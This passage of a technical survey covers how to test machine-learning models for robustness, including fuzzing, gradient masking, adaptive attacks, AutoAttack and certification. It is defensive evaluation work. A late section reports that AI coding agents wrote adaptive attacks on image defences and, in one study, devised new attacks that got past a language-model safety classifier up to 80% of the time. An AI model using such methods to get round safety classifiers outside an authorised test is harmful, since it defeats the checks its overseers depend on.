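They also cut the precision of another digit classifier from 32 bits to 16, a common way to make a model smaller and faster. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the images it tried, the fuzzer found a disagreement using ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, while random search with the same number of changes found no new ones. A change of 0.4 is large even for handwritten digits, so this doesn't show that users would notice the difference. But in both experiments the noisy image is useful for debugging, because the failure itself points to the numerical code.

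The fuzzer in *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) makes changes that a person would recognise. It shifts, scales, shears or rotates each picture at most once, because several such changes in a row can make the picture meaningless. It can adjust contrast, brightness, blur and noise repeatedly, as long as either few pixels change or no pixel changes much. It saves the pictures that the model gets wrong, and keeps the others for further changes if, as a batch, they increase coverage.

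Xie and colleagues ran the fuzzer on seven image classifiers for 24 hours with each of six coverage measures. The table gives the average coverage over the seven models and the total number of failing images.

| Measure | What it counts | Coverage before and after | Failing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Active neurons | 28.3%, 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | Sections of each neuron's normal output range | 28.8%, 75.8% | 34,600 |
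| Boundary | Outputs above or below the normal range | 0.4%, 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | Outputs above the normal range | 0.2%, 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | Neurons that are ever among the k most active | 41.4%, 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | Neurons that are ever among the k least active | 28.2%, 32.2% | 54,200 |

Larger gains in coverage did not mean more failures found. Searching with the k-multisection measure raised its coverage by 47 points but found the second-fewest failing images, while searching with the bottom-k measure raised its coverage by only 4 points and found the most. Plain neuron coverage found the fewest failures overall, although it found the most on one small network that classifies digits.

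On ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network, the search guided by plain neuron coverage found no failures. After 24 batches, no further change increased coverage, so the fuzzer stopped adding pictures to its collection. From then on, every new picture was a single mild change away from one already in the collection, which was rarely enough to cause an error. Xie and colleagues did not include a search without coverage in this count, so we can't tell from it whether any of the six measures helped.

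### Does neuron coverage track faults?

Coverage is based on the assumption that a network should be less likely to contain undetected bugs if tests have exercised more of its behaviour, as Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. Much research relied on this assumption, and according to *RobOT* (2021), most existing work on testing deep networks used neuron coverage or a variant of it.

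Early evidence suggested that neuron coverage is a weak measure of how well a classifier has been tested. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random test images activate nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier, yet 25 images are too few to test it well. An example that Pei and colleagues use to argue for coverage also shows its weakness. They imagine a network with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, which mislabels a clown with a red nose as a car. An ordinary face activates the first neuron and a red car activates the second, so those two pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination that fails.

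Two studies then tested the assumption. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found adversarial examples throughout the small regions into which coverage measures divide a network's states, while natural inputs were sparse there. They concluded that earlier tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term to existing attacks to increase coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, inputs that were less natural, and a stronger bias towards particular output classes.

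In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accepted that counting neurons one at a time reveals little about a test set, but defended a revised form of coverage that measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. This measure correlated with the diversity of the test set, and searches that used it found more varied errors. TensorFuzz also compares whole sets of activations, and it beat random search. Developers of new fuzzers are still dealing with the dispute. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, cites the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues. The evidence supports using new activations to guide a search, but a high coverage percentage is not a reason to trust a model.

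Activations can also show which classes a model confuses. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, recorded how often each neuron was active for each predicted class. Suppose two neurons are active for 90% and 20% of the pictures labelled "skier", 80% and 30% of those labelled "mountain", and 10% and 90% of those labelled "cow". The Euclidean distance between these pairs of rates is 0.14 for skier and mountain but 1.06 for skier and cow, so a tester would check whether the model confuses skiers with mountains.

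On average, 72.6% of the confusion errors this method reported were real. It found hundreds of errors even in models designed to resist small perturbations. It needs neither generated images nor correct labels, and it gives the developer the names of two classes, which are much easier to act on than a list of neurons.

### Finding and repairing groups of failures

A search can produce thousands of failing images, far more than a developer can inspect. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) groups similar failures so that people only have to label each group. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network turns such a list back into an image. The possible lists form the latent space. For handwritten digits, each list has ten numbers, and changing them slightly can alter the digit's style, whereas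 a small change to the pixels would only add noise.

The method has five steps:

1. Encode every training image, add a little random noise to its list of numbers and decode the result. Save the new image if the classifier's label differs from the original image's correct label.
2. Group the saved images by their position in the latent space. The clustering method works out the number of groups from the data, up to a limit of 100.
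3. Draw ten images from each group and show each one to five people, who choose a label or "none of the above". If the people's majority label differs from the classifier's on more than half of the images, the group is a failure region. The most common correct label then applies to every image drawn from that region.
4. Draw 256 new images from each region for retraining and another 256 for testing.
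5. Retrain the classifier on the original data D and the failure images D_f together, by minimising

$$L(D)+\lambda\,L(D_f)$$

A larger λ gives more weight during training to classifying the failure images correctly. Slack and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary training or validation data.

The grouping saves a lot of labelling. The digit classifier had 19 failure regions, which required 19 × 10 × 5 = 950 judgements, plus those spent on groups that turned out not to be failures. These judgements provided labels for 9,728 images. If five people had labelled each image separately, they would have made 48,640 judgements.

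The developer can also describe each region. One contained thin 6s that the classifier labelled as 1s, and one for the traffic-sign classifier contained 50 km/h signs that it labelled as 80 km/h.

Slack and colleagues compared the full method with retraining on labelled but ungrouped failures. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| | Digits | House numbers | German traffic signs |
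|---|---|---|---|
| Failure regions found | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Accuracy on the regions before repair | 29.1 | 31.2 | 27.8 |
| After retraining on ungrouped failures | 58.3 | 65.4 | not tested |
| After retraining with Defuse | 96.4 | 99.9 | 85.6 |
| Ordinary test accuracy before repair | 98.3 | 93.2 | 98.7 |
| Ordinary test accuracy after Defuse | 99.1 | 92.8 | 97.7 |

For each region, these gains were measured on test images from the same group as the retraining images. For house numbers and traffic signs, Slack and colleagues drew the test images from very close to the centre of each group, so the two sets must have been nearly alike. The classifier learned to handle those regions, but the test didn't measure whether it also improved on other thin digits or worn signs. The test also favours Defuse over the ungrouped method, which did not train on images drawn from the same regions.

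Slack and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary test accuracy as minor, but for traffic signs the error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, or about 63 more mistakes on 6,315 test images. A developer would have to decide whether fixing eight kinds of failure is worth the extra mistakes.

Some of the apparent failures may have been ambiguous images rather than classifier errors. In the digit regions, an average of 78.9% of workers agreed with the majority label, compared with 87.2% for other generated images. For house numbers, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%. The researchers labelled the traffic-sign groups themselves because the workers could not be expected to know 43 types of German sign.

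The generator also limits what the search can find, and Slack and colleagues left larger generators to later work. Attacks can now search inside diffusion models, which produce detailed photographs. The November 2026 comparison of score-based and transfer attacks used this approach. A developer could use such an attack for the first step of Defuse. They would still need to group and label the images, and the labelling would matter more because these attacks don't limit how much an image changes.

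### Natural images that cause errors

A developer can look for failures by pasting one ordinary picture into another instead of generating a failing image. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates this search with a method called SNAFUE. In one example, pasting a cat into pictures of envelopes made an ImageNet classifier label them as cartons.

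For each pair of classes, such as envelope and carton, the search first uses an image generator to create ten artificial patches that make the classifier mistake pictures of the first class for the second, the target. It then runs the patches through the classifier and compares the activations of the second-to-last layer with those of 265,457 natural images. It selects the 300 most similar images, leaving out any for which the target is already among the classifier's ten most likely classes. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 pictures and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability the most.

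Comparing activations makes the search practical. Pasting every natural image into 50 pictures would take 13.3 million forward passes for each pair of classes, or about 22 minutes at 10,000 passes a second. The 5,000 pairs in the main experiment would take about 77 days. The final test of 300 images takes 15,000 passes, or 1.5 seconds. Creating the artificial patches takes most of the remaining time.

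The 5,000 pairs matched each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with each of the five classes that the model most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches that the search selected, 6.9% caused the intended error at least half of the time. In a control with patches cut from real pictures of the target class, 10.4% did so. The control patches have an advantage, though, because "carton" is a reasonable label for a picture with a carton pasted into it.

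The method did much worse on unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier label clothing as traffic objects, because a vehicle that makes this mistake might fail to recognise a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, although 54% worked on at least one picture.

The results are easy to interpret. Some point to the training data. For example, pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem bicycle made the classifier label it a tricycle, presumably because children often appear with tricycles. Others have no such explanation, like the black and white birds that led to the label "killer whale". In a related experiment, Casper and colleagues planted faults in a network and compared nine tools for helping people find them. SNAFUE and the artificial patches it starts from did best overall, but combinations of tools did better than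 any single one.

### A search on credit records

Someone who knows the subject can read a row of a table directly, so a search on tabular data needs no image generator. A notebook by Hall (2019) contains code for the kind of search that he and Burt recommend, applied to credit default. The model is a set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, rather than a deep network. Hall trained it on 2005 records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. He constrained it so that a later repayment could never lower the predicted risk of default and a larger payment could never raise it.

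Hall chose a customer whose prediction depended heavily on the latest repayment status. This customer had a credit limit of 40,000 Taiwan dollars, was two months late, and had a predicted default risk of 59.5%. Hall then tried ten values for each of the four columns with the most influence on the model, which were two repayment statuses and the two latest payments. This gave 10⁴ = 10,000 versions of the customer's record, with everything else unchanged.

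The lowest prediction was 2.7%. One of the records that produced it had a latest payment of 528,499 dollars, about 13 times the customer's credit limit. The highest prediction was 60.9%, for a record in which the customer had paid nothing and was at least five months late. This was only 1.4 points above the original prediction, so the search could lower this customer's predicted risk much further than it could raise it.

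Hall found the most illogical predictions among records that combined a very late repayment status with very large payments. The model predicted a high risk of default even when the payment exceeded the customer's credit limit. Hall argues that such a customer technically cannot default. The constraint did not prevent this error, because it stops larger payments from raising the predicted risk but doesn't require them to lower it.

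These records are probably too strange to occur in practice. The search also used impossible values, such as a repayment status of 6.27 months on a scale of whole numbers. But the records point to a more ordinary fault in the model, which relies too heavily on the latest repayment status. When Hall changed this status from 0 to two months late for every test customer, the average predicted risk rose from 17.6% to 55.7%, and the model's loss on customers who did not default rose from 0.17 to 0.81.

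Leaving a field blank was a simpler way to fool the model. When Hall deleted the latest repayment status, the model processed the customer exactly as if the status were −2, the best value in the data. For the customer he had chosen, this reduced the predicted risk from 59.5% to 15.1%. The training data had no blanks, so it gave no basis for handling them this way. If the lender's system accepts blanks, an applicant could exploit this without inventing any payments.

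Hall also ran the model on a million random records, but this test covered much less than a million records could have. His code resets the random number generator before filling each column, so every column gets the same sequence of random draws. A customer with a high credit limit is therefore also old, with high bills and late repayments. The test never included a young customer with a high limit, for example. Drawing each column independently would fix this.

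### Which search to use

| Search | Main costs | How realistic the failures are | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model comparison and fuzzing | From a second per failure to a day per run; DeepXplore also needs several models | Good for lighting and rotation, poor for random noise | The change that caused the error, or a fault in the numerical code |
| Generated or pasted images | An image generator, and people to label or interpret the results | Familiar objects and styles, but some have unclear labels or unlikely combinations | A type of image or a misleading object |
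| Changes to records | 10,000 predictions per customer | Poor unless the search excludes impossible values | The columns and values behind a bad prediction |

For an image classifier, it is best to start with changes in lighting, position and rotation, because they need no generator and rarely change the correct label. Defuse is worth the extra work when the developer has too many failures to inspect and can get people to label them. SNAFUE suits a developer who suspects that the model relies on background objects.

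For tabular data, a search like Hall's takes so little effort that developers have little reason to skip it. The developer should include blank values if the real system accepts them, and start from several customers' records, since a search from one record may miss a fault that affects other customers.

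## Judging a search that finds little

If an attack leaves a model with a robust accuracy of 80%, the model may be hard to fool, or the attack may have missed failures within the budget. Researchers have often published defences after testing them with attacks that were too weak. Developers can learn what to check from the work that exposed the flaws in those defences.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when they give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. Earlier examples were the PDF detectors with nearly flat scores and the CIFAR-10 network whose logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence can also mask gradients through its design, by including a step with no usable derivative, making random changes, or running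 a very long computation.

Rounding is a simple example of a step with no usable derivative. Suppose a developer rounds both inputs to one decimal place before passing them to the earlier linear classifier, which outputs "yes" when 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is positive. A tiny change to the input (0.6, 0.4) then has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. Rounding has made the classifier easier to fool, even though the failed search makes it look perfectly robust. The input (0.549, 0.451) rounds to (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0 and the label is "no". Each coordinate changed by only 0.051, whereas the classifier without rounding withstood any change below 0.10.

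Athalye and colleagues attack such models with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards, including the rounding. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g barely changes its input, the attack can treat it as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

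For the rounded classifier, this gives the original gradient, (3, −2), and one ℓ∞ step of 0.06 changes the label. The attack must use the real g in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective or failed completely.

A model that makes random changes, such as resizing each image by a random amount, has a different gradient every time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n random draws r₁, …, rₙ:

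$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

For one defence that randomly switched off neurons, ten draws per step gave a useful direction.

Other defences adjust the image repeatedly before they classify it. A gradient through 100 repetitions is a product of 100 factors. If each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 13,800, so the gradient is too small or too large to use. The attack can use BPDA to skip the loop when computing the gradient, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

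Masking can also arise in training, without any of these components. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews robustness testing and reports that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings of batch size and learning rate. The paper also describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the search in a poor direction.

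### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the defence under test. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which is masking that results from a defence's design. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The table shows four of the six.

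| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | Rebuild the image from patches of clean images, for example | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Chooses a new size and position for each image | 32.8% | 0% |
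| PixelDefend | Uses an image generator to adjust the picture pixel by pixel | 46% | 9% |

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its developers also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The model was trained on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so it did not learn to resist strong attacks.

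The developers of the resizing defence had tested it with an attack that covered a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and had dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out the larger attack using EOT. They counted a success only if the model misclassified the image in all ten random draws, and accuracy still fell to zero.

Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed.

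Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. About a third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and defeated every one with existing techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to the new defence.

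One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps from one flat level to another, and the gradient gives no information about the next jump. The defense's developers reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss jumped around without reliable progress. They then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies per step, and after 100 steps accuracy was 0.16%. This attack evaluates the model about 2 million times per image, which takes over three minutes at 10,000 evaluations a second.

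A second defence tried to detect adversarial examples. It added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the logits changed too much. PGD was easy to detect because it produces wrong labels with abnormally high confidence, and so was the Carlini and Wagner attack because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues realised that the attack had the wrong goal. They took an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched for a change that gave the original image the same logits:

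$$\min_{x'}\;\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Here z is the vector of logits. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples, compared with the 71.4% its developers had claimed. After Tramèr and colleagues averaged this loss over the random noise, the detector caught none.

No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, but Tramèr and colleagues used much the same method on each. They read the code as well as the paper, worked out which components mattered, and attacked those with the simplest loss that might work. They also checked that a higher loss meant a more successful attack. A loss that rewards extreme confidence fails this check against the detector, because the detector would reject even an image that maximised the loss.

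### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to each incoming image, uses a diffusion model to clean it, and classifies the result. Its supporters hoped the cleaning would remove an attacker's changes along with the noise. The process is random and very long, so it is hard to attack properly.

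In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute the apparent robustness of diffusion-based purification to two faults in the testing. Earlier attacks had used inaccurate gradients, and the tests had run each adversarial example through only one random purification. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults, the defence collapsed. They also prove that a gradient attack on the whole pipeline effectively targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier, by steering the diffusion model into producing adversarial images itself.

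BPDA had not exposed this because it usually computes gradients as if the cleaning step did nothing, which does not suit diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several ways of cleaning images and finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image almost unchanged, so an attack can use this approximation on them. Diffusion models alter even clean images substantially, so the approximate gradient does not match what the model does.

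The single-purification fault matters whenever an attacker can try again. If an adversarial example fools the system in 20% of random draws, a test with one draw would usually count the image as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of success. If the system took a majority vote over 11 draws, the chance of a wrong label would fall to about 1% per submission. Talluri notes that robustness also collapsed in versions with majority voting, so the attacks must have made many images fail in most draws.

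Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, also found that testing a single purification understates the risk from repeated attempts. They add that EOT can be a poor attack here because it averages gradients over all purifications, while their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones.

### Warning signs

Several results should not occur if an attack works properly, and a developer can check for them with a few extra runs. Athalye and colleagues list all of the signs below except the last:

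- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** An attacker with full access can do everything that an outsider can, so gradients should help. In the tests of thermometer encoding, examples from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack left it at 80%.
- **One step beats many.** If FGSM finds more failures than PGD, PGD is probably getting stuck.
- **Random guessing succeeds where gradients fail.** If 100,000 random changes within the budget include an adversarial example, a gradient attack should have found one too.
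- **A larger budget does not help.** Robust accuracy should fall clearly as the budget grows.
- **An unlimited budget does not reach zero accuracy.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can replace the picture with any other picture. Even a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey, so a model can't get more than about 10% right on ten equally common classes.
- **More steps or restarts keep helping.** The attack has not converged, and the current figure is too high.

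When a developer sees any of these signs, the next step is to improve the attack. The reported robust accuracy is not usable until the sign disappears.

The signs can also be absent when the attack is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the published tests of the noise-based detector, partly because its developers had reported little beyond detection rates. They also found that the model in another of the thirteen defences randomly mislabelled 5% to 10% of unmodified test images on any given try, so an attacker could defeat it by submitting the same picture repeatedly. Classifying each clean image several times would have revealed these random errors.

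### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose one attack leaves a model correct on 620 of 1,000 images, and a second leaves it correct on 600. The lower figure suggests a robust accuracy of 60%. But the two attacks break different images, and only 540 survive both. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 54%. The separate totals could not have shown this, since the number of images that survive both could be anywhere from 220 to 600. The developer has to record the result for each image and compute

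$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\;s_a(x_i)$$

where s_a(x_i) is 1 if image i survives attack a and 0 otherwise.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack package counts this way. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones.

| Part | Settings | Maximum passes per image | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 100 steps | 200 | Quick first attack |
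| Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 1,800 | Works whatever the scale of the logits |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | about 2,700 | Looks for the nearest failure |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | Needs no gradients |

The full sequence of attacks takes at most about 9,700 passes per image, or 16 minutes for 1,000 images at 10,000 passes a second. Fragile models take much less time because few of their images reach the later attacks. Square Attack runs last, only on images that all three gradient attacks failed to break. If it breaks many of them, the model is probably masking its gradients.

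Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In almost every case it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The user has no settings to choose, which removes a common source of weak tests. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to this lack of settings, the variety of attacks, and the automatic convergence checks.

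However, AutoAttack is not adaptive, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. If a defence rounds its inputs, the three gradient attacks may fail for the reason given earlier, leaving only the black-box attack, with its 5,000 queries, to find adversarial examples. Stronger attacks also exist for ordinary models. Talluri cites one, designed for imbalanced gradients, that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A developer whose model contains anything unusual should run AutoAttack and then write an attack for that part.

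### How close is the search to the best available?

*Adversarial Frontiers*, the July 2026 paper by Scionis and colleagues, addresses two shortcomings of AutoAttack, which tests one budget at a time and doesn't measure how many failures other attacks would have found. The paper uses a pool of minimum-norm attacks and keeps the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image. Plotting the share of images that survive each budget gives a robustness curve, and the curve from the whole pool is called the "attack frontier".

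To compare a single attack with the frontier, they use a score from an earlier benchmark called AttackBench:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_{\text{frontier}}}$$

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy, ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and A is the area under a curve up to that budget. In the earlier example of five images, one is already misclassified and the other four fail at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. The frontier's area is the average distance, 0.024, with the misclassified image counted as zero. The product ρ(0)ε_min is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If an attack finds a distance of 0.03 instead of 0.02 for one image and matches the frontier on the rest, its area is 0.026 and its optimality is (0.04 − 0.026)/(0.04 − 0.024), or 87.5%.

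Running every attack in full would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that use at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever run raises average optimality the most per pass. The researchers used 17 robust models to select the ensembles and tested the ensembles on 13 others.

At 12,000 passes, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 new models for ℓ2 changes and on 10 for ℓ∞ changes. At the standard budgets, for which AutoAttack is specialised, the ensemble found at least as many failures on all 13 models under ℓ2, and robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average than under AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, it was 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. The ℓ∞ results were less favourable. The ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and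 AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. A developer who needs only the ℓ∞ figure at 8/255 therefore has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

The curves are more useful for choosing between models. Under ℓ2, one CIFAR-10 model leads another by 70.3% to 58.9% at the standard budget of 0.5, but the order reverses at larger budgets. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking as the budget varied. Rankings also depend on the norm. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by the area under their curves, the model that came first under ℓ∞ came 16th under ℓ2.

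The curves can also save time, because more passes can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new model without running the rest.

An optimality of 100% means only that an attack did as well as the whole pool. The pool contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it does not fairly test models that hide their gradients. Every attack in the pool could fail for the same reason, and the frontier would then be wrong too.

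### Can AI agents do the adaptive part?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence requires its own analysis. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language models could do that analysis. They collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it wrote an attack that reduced accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

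General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then divided the work into four steps, which a human tester could sensibly follow in the same order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the first round of tests, and the table shows how many of the 51 published defences it got through each step.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
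| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find adversarial examples with one gradient step | 13 |
| Extend this to a full PGD attack | 11 |

Many failures were ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Other failures came from poor judgement about gradients. In one case, the agent made up a gradient for a step that had no derivative, and this gradient just added up the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

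Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified versions but only about 13% of the published implementations. In the later conference version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified versions and 30% of the published ones. A combination of agents broke 87% and 37%, respectively.

These models are now several generations old, and current ones are far better at long programming tasks, so 37% is best read as a minimum for what agents can do today. Agents can also devise new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 existing attacks on language models and a fixed amount of compute. The best of the agents' new attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against one safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. Language models are a different kind of target from image classifiers, but the result is good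 evidence that the search for attacks can be automated.

A developer can therefore reasonably ask an agent to write an adaptive attack. A successful attack is easy to verify by running the model on the returned images and checking that each is within the budget. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, and the same warning signs apply to it. The developer should also ask for more than basic tests. For example, the task in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient test, but FGSM takes only one gradient step, which can't establish that a model is robust.

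### Proving that no failure exists

Attacks can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy, so they give an upper bound. A proof, or certificate, gives a lower bound. If attacks leave 540 of 1,000 images correct, and a verifier proves that no change within the budget can alter the label on 400 of them, robust accuracy is between 40% and 54%, because the other 140 images remain undecided.

The simplest method of proof is to calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. Consider a small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

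$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2-0.1)$$

$$s=h_1-2h_2-0.3$$

The label is "yes" if the score s is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.1 and the score is 0.5. The table shows the ranges of values through the network when each input can change by up to ε.

| Quantity | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
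| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Lowest possible s | 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1 |

At ε = 0.05, the score can't fall below 0.2, so the label is always "yes". At ε = 0.10, the lower limit is negative, so the method proves nothing. A negative limit doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists, because the calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no input can have both.

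A more exact method treats the two states of the second neuron separately. If x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 is negative, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the score is −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.1, which is lowest at (0.7, 0.3), where it equals 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, which proves the label for ε = 0.10 as well. The same calculation gives 0.125 as the true limit on ε, whereas simple ranges prove the label only up to about 0.083.

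Checking cases separately quickly takes a lot of computation. Every neuron that could be on or off within the budget doubles the possible number of cases, so 30 such neurons can give more than a billion. Verifiers use better bounds to rule out many cases together, but large networks and large budgets still leave many neurons undecided. Simple ranges take little computation for networks of any size, but they tend to widen at each layer until they are too wide to prove anything.

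A certificate also depends on the verifier being correct. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of test problems that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Developers can check for such bugs by running a strong attack on images the verifier has certified. Any adversarial example within the certified budget shows an error in the proof or the software.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal structure. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, where p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm smaller than

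$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. The guarantee holds because moving the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small move leaves the old and new clouds largely overlapping. After a change of length 0.2, for example, the label's probability must still be at least 68%.

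The developer has to estimate p from samples, which limits the guarantee. If all 1,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, R rises only to 0.95. At 10,000 passes a second, certifying 1,000 images with that many copies each takes nearly three hours. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the released system has to classify many noisy copies of every input.

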